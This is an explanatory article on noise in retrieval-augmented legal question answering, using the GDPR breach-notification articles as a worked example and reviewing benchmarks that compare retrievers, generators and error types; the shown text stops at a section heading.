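# Legal question answering with retrieved documents that are noisy and mixed

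## How legal question answering from retrieved documents works, and what counts as noise

Legal question answering is the task of answering questions about the law in ordinary written language. A language model can attempt it from memory, but it may have learned almost nothing about an obscure judgment, and it will have learned nothing about an amendment that parliament passed last month. Large legal research companies, including LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, therefore build their AI tools on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that researchers at Facebook AI introduced in 2020. A RAG system has a retriever, which searches a collection of documents stored as shorter passages, and a generator, a language model that writes an answer from the passages the retriever finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare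 adding retrieval to switching from a closed-book exam to an open-book one.

Retrieved documents help a system answer a legal question when they contain the relevant passage, but a retriever rarely returns only that passage. Noise is anything in the retrieved text that does not help to answer the question, from a stray page number to a law that does not apply. Following one question through the system from beginning to end shows where noise gets in.

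### From a file to a ranked list of passages

The question is how soon a company must report a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* (2016), requires the company, which the regulation calls the "controller", to notify the national privacy regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The company doesn't have to do this if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, requires the company to also tell the people affected "without undue delay", but only when the risk to them is high, and it sets no limit in hours.

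Before a system can answer questions from statutes and judgments, software has to convert them from web pages, PDFs or scans into plain text, which often still contains running headers, page numbers and footnote marks. Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2023), in *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a system over 27,942 articles of Belgian law and removed the nested brackets, superscripts and footnotes left by successive amendments. They also kept the full path of headings above each article, from the name of the statute down to the subsection. Without its chapter heading, an article often gives little clue to its subject.

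The system then cuts the text into passages. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) cut the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code into passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages shared 120 tokens, so a sentence at a cut would usually appear whole in one of them. They chose not to cut at article boundaries because articles differ so much in length. Article 33 of the GDPR has fewer than 300 words, so a 600-token passage that starts with it runs well into Article 34.

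Next comes the index. For a search by words, the index records which passages contain which words. BM25 is the standard scoring formula for such a search, and Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, a survey of RAG methods, give it as follows:

$$\text{Score}(x,d)=\sum_{t\in x\cap d}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

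Here *x* is the question, *d* is a passage, and the sum runs over the words that both contain. *f(t,d)* is the number of times word *t* occurs in the passage. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain and close to zero for words like "the". The length of the passage is |*d*|, the average length is avgdl, and *k* and *b* are settings. With *k* at the common value of 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 1.0 times its IDF, two contribute 1.38 times, and ten contribute 1.96 times. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, however often the word occurs. The setting *b* lowers the scores of long passages. At the usual 0.75, a single occurrence in an article five times the average length contributes 0.38 times its IDF instead of 1.0.

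A user asking the breach question will type "company", "report" and "GDPR". Article 33 contains none of these words. It uses "controller" and "notify" instead. Only "personal", "data" and "breach" add to the score, and those three words appear in many other laws.

Embedding search gets round the vocabulary problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever embeds the question and every passage separately, then ranks the passages by how well the lists match, typically by their dot product:

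$$\text{Score}(x,d)=\phi_q(x)^{\top}\phi_d(d)$$

The two functions φ are the trained networks that encode questions and passages. "Report" and "notify" now count as near neighbours. But the method measures only resemblance, which can mislead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, in which a different judge wrote the opinion. They think the invented name was probably close, in the embedding, to the word "judge" and to a plaintiff whose surname was Luther.

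Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Some then use a reranker, a slower model that reorders the candidate passages. It processes the question together with each passage, whereas embedding search encodes them separately. A reranker is better suited to distinguishing a passage that sets a deadline from one that only mentions breaches. It cannot detect that a passage is no longer law unless the text or its labels indicate this.

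The best passages go into a prompt together with the question and some instructions. Das and colleagues passed on the top ten, about 6,000 tokens, which was as much as the smallest of their generators could comfortably hold. How the passages enter the prompt matters for noise. Sunil and colleagues first describe RAG as a weighted sum:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{d\in D}P(y\mid x,d)\,P(d\mid x)$$

In this version the generator works from each passage *d* separately, and a passage that the retriever rated low contributes little to the final answer *y*. The same survey also gives a simpler step-by-step procedure, which most systems use. It joins the question and all the passages into one long text and generates the answer from that, without the retriever's weights. A misleading passage ranked ninth is then in the same text as the right one ranked first, and the generator can combine words from both.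 The answer usually includes citations, which the software turns into links. A working link shows that the cited document exists, but the reader still has to check whether the document supports the sentence.

### One passage, two deadlines

Here is a passage the retriever might return for the breach question. This constructed example condenses the wording of the two articles and adds the kind of page header PDFs leave behind.

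> Article 33. The controller shall notify a personal data breach to the supervisory authority competent under Article 55 without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. […]
>
> Regulation (EU) 2016/679 — page 52
>
> Article 34. Where the breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, the controller shall communicate it to them without undue delay. The communication shall contain the information in points (b), (c) and (d) of Article 33(3). […]

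The passage contains everything needed for a correct answer, but a generator could still write, "The company must notify the supervisory authority and the people affected within 72 hours (Articles 33 and 34)." It is easy to apply the 72-hour limit to both duties by mistake, because the user's word "report" covers both and 72 is the only number of hours in the passage. "Without undue delay" appears in both articles, and in Article 33 it is next to the 72 hours, so it can look like shorthand for that figure. Article 34 also refers back to Article 33, but only for the content of the message, not its timing. The page header falls where a reader would want a clear break.

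A company that relies on the mistaken answer may wait until the third day to warn customers whose bank details are already circulating, even though "without undue delay" could require a warning on the first. It may also notify customers of a minor breach when Article 34 doesn't require it. Researchers try to measure such errors with noise sensitivity, the share of an answer's claims that can be traced to a retrieved passage but do not appear in the expert-approved reference answer.

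### What counts as noise

The header and the stray half of Article 34 are only two of the things that can go wrong in retrieved legal text. The main types are these:

- Formatting and scanning errors. The official UK legislation website prints the heading of the British version of Article 33 as *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*, but with an amendment marker fused to the next word, so that extracted text reads "[F1the Commissioner]".
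- Irrelevant text inside a useful passage. For a user who wants only the regulator's deadline, the list in Article 33(3) of what the notification must contain is dead weight.
- Distractors, passages that resemble the question closely but do not answer it. Article 35 of the regulation on Europol, the EU's police agency, is headed *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* (2016), word for word the heading of GDPR Article 34, and has no bearing on an ordinary company.
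- The right clause from the wrong document. The UK's Article 33 has the same 72 hours in almost the same words, but a French company that follows it would write to the British Commissioner.
- Outdated or non-binding law. A proposal to replace the 72 hours with 96 is public, recent and not in force.

The last type affected the breach question in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission had proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches, according to the law firm McDermott in *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. On 21 October the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, issued a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), announcing its own negotiating position, which also contains the 96-hour deadline. Talks on a final text have to wait until the European Parliament has settled its stance, according to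 White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 3 November the Spanish news site Diario Sabemos reminded its readers, in *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), that no obligation had changed. A collection that includes any of these pages without labelling their status contains a fluent passage with the wrong deadline, and a retriever that favours recent documents would rank that passage above the law itself.

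A program can often detect a fused footnote marker from the text alone, but it can't tell from a clause's wording that the clause comes from another country's statute or has been repealed. Whether text is noise also depends on the question. The opening of Article 34 is noise for a question about the regulator but central to one about customers. Das and colleagues count a passage as relevant if it supports any claim in the reference answer, so a passage with one useful line and 500 tokens of clutter counts as relevant.

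Legal collections are prone to this noise because their documents have so little in common. Statutes come in numbered articles of very uneven length. In the Belgian collection of Louis and colleagues, the articles that bear on citizens' questions have a median length of 84 words, but 1,515 articles exceed 500 words and the longest runs to several thousand. Splitting laws into passages of a fixed length therefore gives different results for different laws. The articles of Luxembourg's civil code are typically shorter than the GDPR's, and Das and colleagues think this is why their 600-token passages from the code so often mixed relevant articles with irrelevant ones. Judgments are long, continuous arguments, and the court's ruling may be a page away from its summary of the losing side's case. Contracts repeat nearly identical clauses across hundreds of agreements, so the notice period in one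 looks like the answer to a question about another. Commentary, such as textbooks and law-firm briefings, is not legally binding, but it uses words like "company" and "report" where the statute has "controller" and "notify", which helps it match ordinary people's questions.

Authority and date affect all of these. Magesh and colleagues point out that the applicable rule can depend on the court, the year and special conditions that the user never mentioned. They also note that judges build case law on earlier precedents, so the answer may be spread across several documents or appear in none. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law in the United States with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, real and still good law, in which a court had described the *Casey*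 rule, so checking whether the cited case was still good law would not have revealed the error.

### Correct, grounded and misgrounded answers

That answer was false but had a real source behind it, a difference that the labels "right" and "wrong" don't capture. Magesh and colleagues separate correctness from groundedness. An answer is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant to the question, and a single inaccuracy makes it incorrect. Groundedness concerns the link between the answer and its sources, and the word has two meanings. Computer scientists treat an answer as grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not they are the right passages. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter, legal sense, in which the answer must cite law that governs the case. They call an answer misgrounded if it cites a real source that doesn't support it or a source from the wrong jurisdiction.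 They apply the labels "grounded" and "misgrounded" only to correct answers.

The table uses invented answers to a French company's breach question to show how the labels differ. The labels follow the definitions of Magesh and colleagues.

| Answer | Source cited | Do the retrieved passages support it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible | GDPR Article 33 | Yes | Correct and grounded |
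| The same | GDPR Article 34 | Yes, but not the article cited | Correct but misgrounded |
| The same | UK version of Article 33 | Yes | Correct but misgrounded |
| The same | None | Yes | Correct but ungrounded |
| Notify the regulator and the people affected within 72 hours | GDPR Articles 33 and 34 | No | Incorrect |
| Notify the regulator within 96 hours | The Council's negotiating position | Yes | Incorrect |

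Magesh and colleagues count incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They class refusals and answers without citations as only incomplete, since neither makes a false claim about a source. Companies have used the word more loosely. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, it is true of every row in the table that has a citation. In the bottom row, the generator reproduced its source faithfully but the user still got the law wrong, so a test that checked only faithfulness to the passages would give that answer a perfect score.

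### Where the fault might lie

One view is that a competent generator will usually answer correctly if it receives the governing passage and has little chance if it doesn't, so effort should go into better retrievers and ranking.

Others argue instead that the generator is at fault, because it can have the right passage in its prompt and still attach the deadline from one article to the duty in another. They worry most about partly relevant passages, where the correct rule and the misleading one are a few lines apart.

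Others trace the problem to how the documents were prepared. They argue that if someone had removed the page header, split the text between Articles 33 and 34, and labelled each piece with its law, country and date, the retriever and the generator would have had little to get wrong.

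## The view that finding the right passage decides the result

If finding the right passage decides the result, a better retriever should improve legal answers more than a better generator does. Butler and Butler (2026) tested this in *Legal RAG Bench* by swapping retrievers and generators independently and measuring how each swap changed the answers.

### Six systems and one criminal law manual

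Their collection is the Criminal Charge Book, a manual from the Judicial College of Victoria, in Australia, that helps judges instruct juries. They split it by chapter and subchapter, then split the longer sections again so that no passage exceeded 512 tokens, which gave 4,876 passages. They then drew passages at random and wrote 100 questions, each meant, as far as possible, to require one particular passage to answer. They worded each question very differently from its passage to force the retriever to work from meaning. Experts wrote a full reference answer to every question.

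The retriever was one of three embedding models, either OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large, Google's Gemini Embedding 001, or Kanon 2 Embedder, which the company Isaacus built for legal text. The generator was either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. Each of the six combinations answered the same 100 questions, with all other settings left at their defaults.

GPT-5.2 also marked the 600 answers. It counted an answer as correct if the answer entailed the reference answer, and as grounded if the retrieved passages supported it. Butler and Butler reviewed the marking and put its accuracy at 99%. Retrieval accuracy is the share of questions for which the retriever found the passage that Butler and Butler had used to write the question.

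| Embedding model | Generator | Listed passage found (%) | Correct (%) | Grounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 95 | 95 |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 86 | 93 | 97 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 77 | 96 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 52 | 76 | 87 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 53 | 73 | 82 |

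Correctness averaged 74.0% with Gemini Embedding 001, 76.5% with Text Embedding 3 Large and 94.0% with Kanon 2 across the two generators. It averaged 80.7% with GPT-5.2 and 82.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro across the three embedding models. Changing the embedding model moved average correctness by as much as 20 points, compared with 1.6 points for changing the generator.

To check that these differences were more than luck, Butler and Butler fitted a linear model:

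$$y_{eli}=\alpha_i+\beta_e+\gamma_l+\delta_{el}+\varepsilon_{eli}$$

Here *y* is 1 if embedding model *e* and generator *l* answered question *i* correctly and 0 otherwise. α measures how easy the question is, β the contribution of the embedding model, γ that of the generator, and δ any further gain or loss from a particular pairing. The remaining error is ε. Because all six systems answered the same questions, their results on any one question are not independent, and the standard errors allow for this. A Wald test compares each estimated effect with its uncertainty. For a single effect, the test statistic is (estimate / standard error)².

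The embedding model clearly affected correctness (test statistic 28.63, p < 0.001). The generator had no statistically significant effect (0.46, p = 0.499), and neither did the interaction (0.08, p = 0.962), so there was no sign that any pair of embedding model and generator worked unusually well together. The generator result doesn't rule out a modest difference, though. A statistic of 0.46 on a gap of under two points implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the data would also fit a true difference of five or six points between the generators, but not one of 20.

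A wrong answer can have several things wrong with it, and Butler and Butler use a fixed order to decide which fault to record:

1. Hallucination: the retrieved passages do not support the answer, even if the answer happens to be correct.
2. Retrieval error: the passages support the answer, but it is incorrect and the listed passage is missing.
3. Reasoning error: the passages support the answer and the listed passage is there, but the answer is still incorrect.

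They put hallucination first because a lawyer can check a wrong answer against its source and reject it, but an unsupported answer has no source to check. A correct, grounded answer counts as a success even if the listed passage wasn't retrieved, since another passage must have contained the answer.

Two mistaken answers to the data breach question show the effect of this order. An answer of 96 hours, copied from the Council's negotiating position, would count as a retrieval error if Article 33 was missing from the retrieved passages. An answer that also applied Article 33's 72 hours to customers would count as a hallucination because no passage supports it, even though the generator had the right text and misread it. The reasoning category therefore leaves out many of the errors that a lawyer would call bad reasoning. Hallucinations made up 4% of answers with Kanon 2, 8.5% with Text Embedding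 3 Large and 13% with Gemini Embedding 001. Butler and Butler infer that poor passages lead the generator to hallucinate, and that many errors people blame on the generator start with the retriever.

*Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support from China. Li and colleagues wrote 2,475 questions on 480 Chinese laws and regulations and ran four RAG frameworks with three generators each. Changing the framework while keeping the same generator moved the overall score by 17 to 18 points out of 100, while changing the generator within a framework moved it by only 0.3 to 5. These numbers deserve some caution. In all twelve combinations, the overall score is 3.1 to 3.4 points above the share of questions for which the retriever found the right text, which is a surprisingly constant gap for two separate measurements. The paper also lists one set of retrieval figures under two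 different generators in different tables. Finally, the framework that Li and colleagues built also checks its own draft answers, so the differences between frameworks may not come from retrieval alone.

### What the comparison left out

Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code so that others can repeat the work. But the large effect of the embedding model depends on their own product. Without Kanon 2, the two remaining embedding models differ by 2.5 points in correctness and the two generators by 1.5. In groundedness, the generators differ by 9.5 points, more than the 4.5 points between the embedding models.

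Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, tested Kanon 2 on a different collection of 1,117 documents, mostly Canadian judgments. They scored retrievers by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. With passages of up to 8,192 characters, Kanon 2 scored 0.388 and Gemini Embedding 001 scored 0.487. Kanon 2 also scored below the other embedding models at the two smaller passage sizes tested. Adding Isaacus's own reranker raised its score to 0.449. Kanon 2 had led by 33 points in retrieval accuracy on the Victorian manual, but it came last among the embedding models on the Canadian collection. The two tests differ, since the Canadian questions usually have several relevant documents each, but a law firm could not safely choose a retriever from either one and would have to test the candidates on its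 own documents.

Legal RAG Bench also made retrieval hard, because its questions avoid the wording of the passages, and reading easy, because one passage is normally enough to answer a question. Real questions often need evidence from several linked statutes. Both generators were among the strongest available in early 2026, so there was little room for them to differ.

Weaker generators would probably have given a different result. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers that four models, with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters, gave despite having received the correct passage. For each model, at least 61% of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The questions were not legal, but including such a small model in the Butlers' table would have made the choice of generator look far more important. An experiment that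 swaps components can only measure differences between the components it includes.

The manual is also the work of one institution, covers one jurisdiction, and consists of Word files with consistent headings. It contains no repealed versions of its rules, near-copies from neighbouring states or scanning errors, and the retriever never has to reject a matching clause from the wrong contract. Messier collections would make the search harder, which might strengthen the case for better retrievers. They would also give the generator more misleading text, and this experiment provides little evidence of how well a generator copes with that.

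### Right answers without the listed passage

Text Embedding 3 Large found the listed passage for 52 of the 100 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 77 correctly, so at least 25 correct answers were written without the listed passage. The judge should have marked answers from memory as ungrounded, but it marked only 4 of the 100 answers that way, so at least 21 of these correct answers were also grounded. Other passages in the manual must have contained enough to answer those questions. Butler and Butler accept that more than one passage may be relevant, and a manual on overlapping offences probably states some rules more than once.

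The retrievers did better than 52% suggests, because they often supplied a suitable passage that was not on the list. This supports the view that retrieval decides the result, since many of those 25 answers came from successful searches. But unlisted passages also make the error labels less reliable. If the retriever finds an unlisted passage that contains the answer and the generator copies the wrong line from it, Butler and Butler's scheme records a retrieval error because the listed passage was missing, even though the generator made the mistake.

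*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) measured how often retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question even though it includes nothing on the answer list. The test was outside law, and systems answered questions in a conversation. When nothing on the list had been retrieved, a model judged the text sufficient in 28% of cases with a simple word search and in 72% with a hybrid of several searches. To check these judgments, the researchers gave the text from the word-based searches to a small generator. It correctly answered 62% to 67% of the cases judged sufficient, against 23% to 30% of those judged insufficient. Without any documents it answered 1%. If the same holds for law, a better retriever will find more good passages that are not on the list, and marking by the list will understate its advantage.

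Lists of relevant documents are especially likely to be incomplete for legal questions, because many judgments can support the same point and a lawyer needs only some of them. Zhao and colleagues had law students and a paralegal search for cases and write reference answers to 532 questions. The instructions at first limited them to ten sources per question and discouraged very long documents, so the lists could not be complete. The median question has four listed documents, and the longest list has 23.

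To see how much this mattered, experts judged the documents that four of the best systems had retrieved for 30 of the questions, and any they found relevant were added to the list. The nDCG scores rose substantially, because documents near the top that had counted as mistakes now counted as hits. Recall, the share of listed documents that a system finds, fell for most systems. This happens when a system found a smaller share of the added documents than of the original ones. For example, a system that found two of four listed documents has a recall of 50%. If the experts add four more, only one of which the system had found, its recall drops to three out of eight, or 37.5%. Only one pair of systems swapped places on each measure, so the original list still works for comparing retrievers, but scores based on it don't measure how often a search will fail a law firm's lawyers.

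### Passages that look right

Even allowing for incomplete lists, finding the right legal passage is hard, mainly because so many other passages resemble it. *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) builds a test from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which often cite a particular paragraph of an earlier judgment. Retrievers were given the citing paragraphs, without the details that would give the citation away, and searched for the cited paragraph among hundreds of thousands of others. Word search with BM25 put a cited paragraph in its top ten for about 77% of the test queries.

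For 69 queries whose citations human experts had also checked, they compared the query with each of about 472,000 candidate paragraphs. They measured similarity by ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that the query and the candidate share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the query. If the query were "the court must hear the applicant" and the candidate "the court may hear the applicant orally", five of the query's six words would match in order, for a score of 0.83, even though changing "must" to "may" turns a duty into an option. For about 67% of the queries, some irrelevant paragraph scored higher than every relevant one.

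This figure measures shared words in order, so an embedding model might not rank the same paragraphs highly. "Irrelevant" here includes paragraphs that nobody had judged. The experts had looked only at the top ten results of one retriever, so some of the distractors may be good law that the court didn't cite. There were also about 472,000 irrelevant paragraphs that could score highly and only a few relevant ones per query, though a real search has the same imbalance.

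Rerankers, an obvious remedy, made the results worse when Rampisela and colleagues tried three of them, without further training, on the top 50 results of a keyword search. The keyword search alone had an nDCG@10 of 0.625. A general-purpose reranker lowered it to 0.583, and two models trained on legal text lowered it to 0.456 and 0.430. A model trained on legal text can evidently still be bad at identifying which of two similar paragraphs the court relied on.

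The Canadian test has a plainer example of a distractor. A user writes that an ex keeps coming back into the house, even after the police have been called, and asks whether there is a real penalty. Two of the systems returned a judgment in which police investigating a murder entered the accused's home, a trailer, without permission. Both situations involve a home, the police and an unwanted entry, but in the judgment it was the police who entered. Another system returned a case about threats and abuse against a partner in an apartment building, which matches the relationship but doesn't involve an unwanted entry.

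### When the right documents are in the prompt

Giving a generator the right documents makes its answers more accurate but still leaves many errors. Zhao and colleagues tested this by restricting the search to the documents on the answer list. They measured accuracy as the share of an answer's claims that also appear in the reference answer. Three generators scored between 42% and 49% with ordinary retrieval and between 58% and 63% with the restricted search, a gain of 14 to 16 points each.

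This large gain supports the case for better search. The 37% to 42% of claims that still didn't match are harder to interpret. Qwen, the most verbose generator, wrote answers almost four times as long as the reference answers, and any extra claim counts against accuracy. When the researchers read 25 of its unmatched claims, 80% were too detailed or irrelevant, and only 8% were hallucinations.

Groundedness improved much less. The documents supported 71% to 77% of claims with ordinary retrieval and 75% to 80% with the right documents, leaving 20% to 29% unsupported. Many of the unsupported claims were harmless, such as sentences introducing the topic, which the marking model penalised because no document contained them. In two samples of 25 unsupported claims, the researchers classed 58% and 40% as real hallucinations. They multiplied the lower share by the lowest rate of unsupported claims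 to get a minimum hallucination rate of about 8%, and took 29% as the maximum. The minimum is a rough estimate from a small sample, but the errors behind it are serious. One answer applied the test for litigation privilege to a question about solicitor-client privilege, because both appeared in a document the model had been given. Another attributed a British Columbia judgment to the courts of Yukon, where the user lived.

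In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) tried to determine how much the retriever, the reranker and the generator each contributed to errors. They used 1,039 questions from the public to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance, together with the officials' replies. For each question, a word search, an embedding search or a mixture of the two picked 200 passages from 41,389 pieces of law, and one of two rerankers chose the best 20. GPT-4o or EXAONE-3.5, a model built for Korean, then wrote the answer, giving twelve set-ups. GPT-4o compared each answer with the official reply twice, once in each order, and the answer counted as correct only if the conclusion and the reasoning matched both times.

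GPT-4o answered 10.4% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 12.5% to 13.8% with it, and 43% to 61% of the verdicts on answers with retrieval were inconclusive. For 52% to 56% of the questions, the 200 passages included none of the laws that the officials had cited. The three search methods missed these laws about equally often, so swapping one for another could not have changed the answers much.

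On ranking, Kim and Lee agree with the view that retrieval matters most. Their regression relates the quality of each answer to the nDCG of the 20 passages in the prompt. In one GPT-4o set-up, going from an nDCG of 0 to a perfect 1 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.16, while a more realistic gain of 0.1 would multiply them by about 1.18. Better ranking had a statistically significant effect on correct answers in only three of the twelve set-ups, but it significantly reduced clearly wrong answers in eight.

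They also report that finding more of the relevant law among the 200 passages was associated with worse answers, and conclude that too much context overwhelms the generator. The design doesn't support this explanation, because the generator always received 20 passages, however many relevant ones the retriever had found. The effect on correct answers was also significant in only two set-ups. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study outside law, gives better evidence that too much context can harm answers. Passing on more passages included the right one more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then fell.

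Kim and Lee seem to flatly contradict Butler and Butler about what causes wrong answers. GPT-4o, acting as judge, attributed about 72% of its own wrong answers to misreading the law and 27% to retrieval. For EXAONE, misreading was the main cause in four set-ups and retrieval in the other two. But the judge's prompt included the question and the two answers without the retrieved passages, so the judge could not check what the generator had been given. The 27% share for retrieval is also hard to believe because the cited laws were missing for more than half of the questions. The ranking result is more useful than the breakdown of errors.

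The best evidence that the generator matters comes from Legal RAG Bench. Swapping Gemini 3.1 Pro for GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness by 9 points with Text Embedding 3 Large and by 10 with Gemini Embedding 001. With Kanon 2, GPT-5.2 was 2 points ahead, but the difference was not significant. The interaction is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 may be much more likely to hallucinate when given irrelevant passages. The judge was GPT-5.2, so the gap is unlikely to come from a judge favouring its own model. With the two weaker retrievers, GPT-5.2's answers were correct only one or two points less often than Gemini's, so measuring correctness alone would barely have revealed the problem. A lawyer checking those answers against the retrieved passages would have noticed it, because GPT-5.2 went beyond the passages in 13 to 18 of every 100 answers and Gemini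 in 4 to 8.

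## The view that the generator misuses partly relevant passages

A generator can also give a poor answer by repeating something from its passages that it should have left out. Partly relevant passages, like the one that runs from Article 33 of the GDPR into Article 34, make that mistake easy. The most direct evidence in law comes from ClaimRAG-LAW, the benchmark that Das and colleagues built from the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. In 13 of its 16 test runs, more than half of the statements marked as incorrect came from partly relevant passages.

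### From an answer to a score

Das and colleagues had GPT-4 write each question and its reference answer from a passage of law, about 1,300 tokens on average, or from a long run of neighbouring passages when they wanted a question that needed several provisions. The answer had to rest entirely on that text. A legal expert with a doctorate, fluent in English and French, spent 55 hours reviewing the material. The final set has 149 questions in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on the civil code. Eight systems answered them, each combining a retriever (BM25 or the embedding model E5-Mistral) with a generator from 2025 or earlier (GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 8x7B).

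The measures come from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and were designed for RAG systems in general. They depend on a program from *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) that splits an answer into claims, meaning small factual statements, and checks each one against another text. Here it checks every claim against the reference answer and against each retrieved passage.

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports. Ru and colleagues call all the other claims "incorrect" and sort them by where they came from:

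$$\text{NS}_{r}=\frac{|C_r|}{|C|}\qquad \text{NS}_{i}=\frac{|C_i|}{|C|}\qquad \text{H}=\frac{|C_0|}{|C|}$$

*C* is the set of all claims in the answer. *C<sub>r</sub>* is the set of incorrect claims supported by a relevant passage, *C<sub>i</sub>* the incorrect claims supported by an irrelevant passage, and *C<sub>0</sub>* the incorrect claims supported by no passage. Their shares of *C* are called relevant noise sensitivity, irrelevant noise sensitivity and hallucination, respectively. A passage counts as relevant if it supports even one reference claim, so most "relevant" passages are only partly relevant.

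Suppose the reference answer to the breach question makes four claims. The company must notify the regulator, it must do so without undue delay, the limit is 72 hours where feasible, and no notice is necessary if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The retriever returns one passage with Articles 33 and 34 and another with the GDPR's article on fines. An invented answer then makes eight claims:

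| Claim in the answer | In the reference answer? | Passage that supports it | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must notify the regulator | Yes | Articles 33 and 34 | Correct |
| It must do so without undue delay | Yes | Articles 33 and 34 | Correct |
| The limit is 72 hours where feasible | Yes | Articles 33 and 34 | Correct |
| A late notice must give reasons for the delay | No | Articles 33 and 34 | Relevant noise |
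| The company must keep a record of the breach | No | Articles 33 and 34 | Relevant noise |
| It must tell customers if the risk to them is high | No | Articles 33 and 34 | Relevant noise |
| The regulator can fine a company that fails to notify | No | Article on fines | Irrelevant noise |
| It must tell customers within 72 hours | No | None | Hallucination |

Precision and relevant noise sensitivity are both 3/8, or 37.5%, and irrelevant noise sensitivity and hallucination are both 12.5%. Recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that the system's answer contains, is 3/4, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 50%. Faithfulness, the share of the system's claims that at least one passage supports, is 7/8.

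The retriever's claim recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that the passages support, is 100% here, and its context precision, the share of passages that are relevant, is 50%. The generator's context utilization, the share of those supported claims that it used, is 75%. Its self-knowledge, the share of its claims that are correct but appear in no passage, is zero.

### Where the incorrect claims came from

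Of the 16 runs, BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR had the most lopsided split between the two kinds of noise. Incorrect claims from relevant passages made up 47.5% of its claims, and incorrect claims from irrelevant passages made up 1.4%, a ratio of about 34 to 1. The table shows the breakdown of claims for the newest generator and the smallest one.

| Law | System | Matched the reference answer (%) | Relevant noise (%) | Irrelevant noise (%) | Hallucination (%) |
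|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | BM25 + GPT-5 | 49.6 | 47.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GDPR | BM25 + Llama | 45.0 | 48.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| GDPR | E5 + GPT-5 | 59.5 | 26.2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| GDPR | E5 + Llama | 47.8 | 31.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| Civil code | BM25 + GPT-5 | 66.4 | 28.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Civil code | BM25 + Llama | 43.6 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 17.9 |
| Civil code | E5 + GPT-5 | 64.5 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Civil code | E5 + Llama | 52.6 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 11.2 |

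Das and colleagues describe relevant noise as consistently much higher than irrelevant noise. It was higher in all 16 runs, but "much higher" describes some runs better than others. For BM25 with Mixtral on the civil code, relevant noise was 20.9% and irrelevant noise was 14.5%.

Ru and colleagues had already found the same gap outside law, using 4,162 questions on subjects from biomedicine to novels. Their best system had a noise sensitivity of 28.9% for relevant passages and 3.5% for irrelevant ones. They infer that generators accept or ignore a passage as a whole, so a generator that uses part of a passage also relies on the rest. If that is right, a passage about fines does little damage to an answer on deadlines, but Article 34 does a lot when it is in the same passage as Article 33.

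On the civil code, only about a third of the passages BM25 retrieved were relevant, yet GPT-5 took nearly eight times as many incorrect claims from them as from the other two thirds. That difference can't be explained by relevant passages filling more of the prompt. On the GDPR this explanation is possible, because about seven in ten of BM25's passages were relevant, and even a generator that copied at random would draw mostly on them.

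### How much of the 47.5% is error

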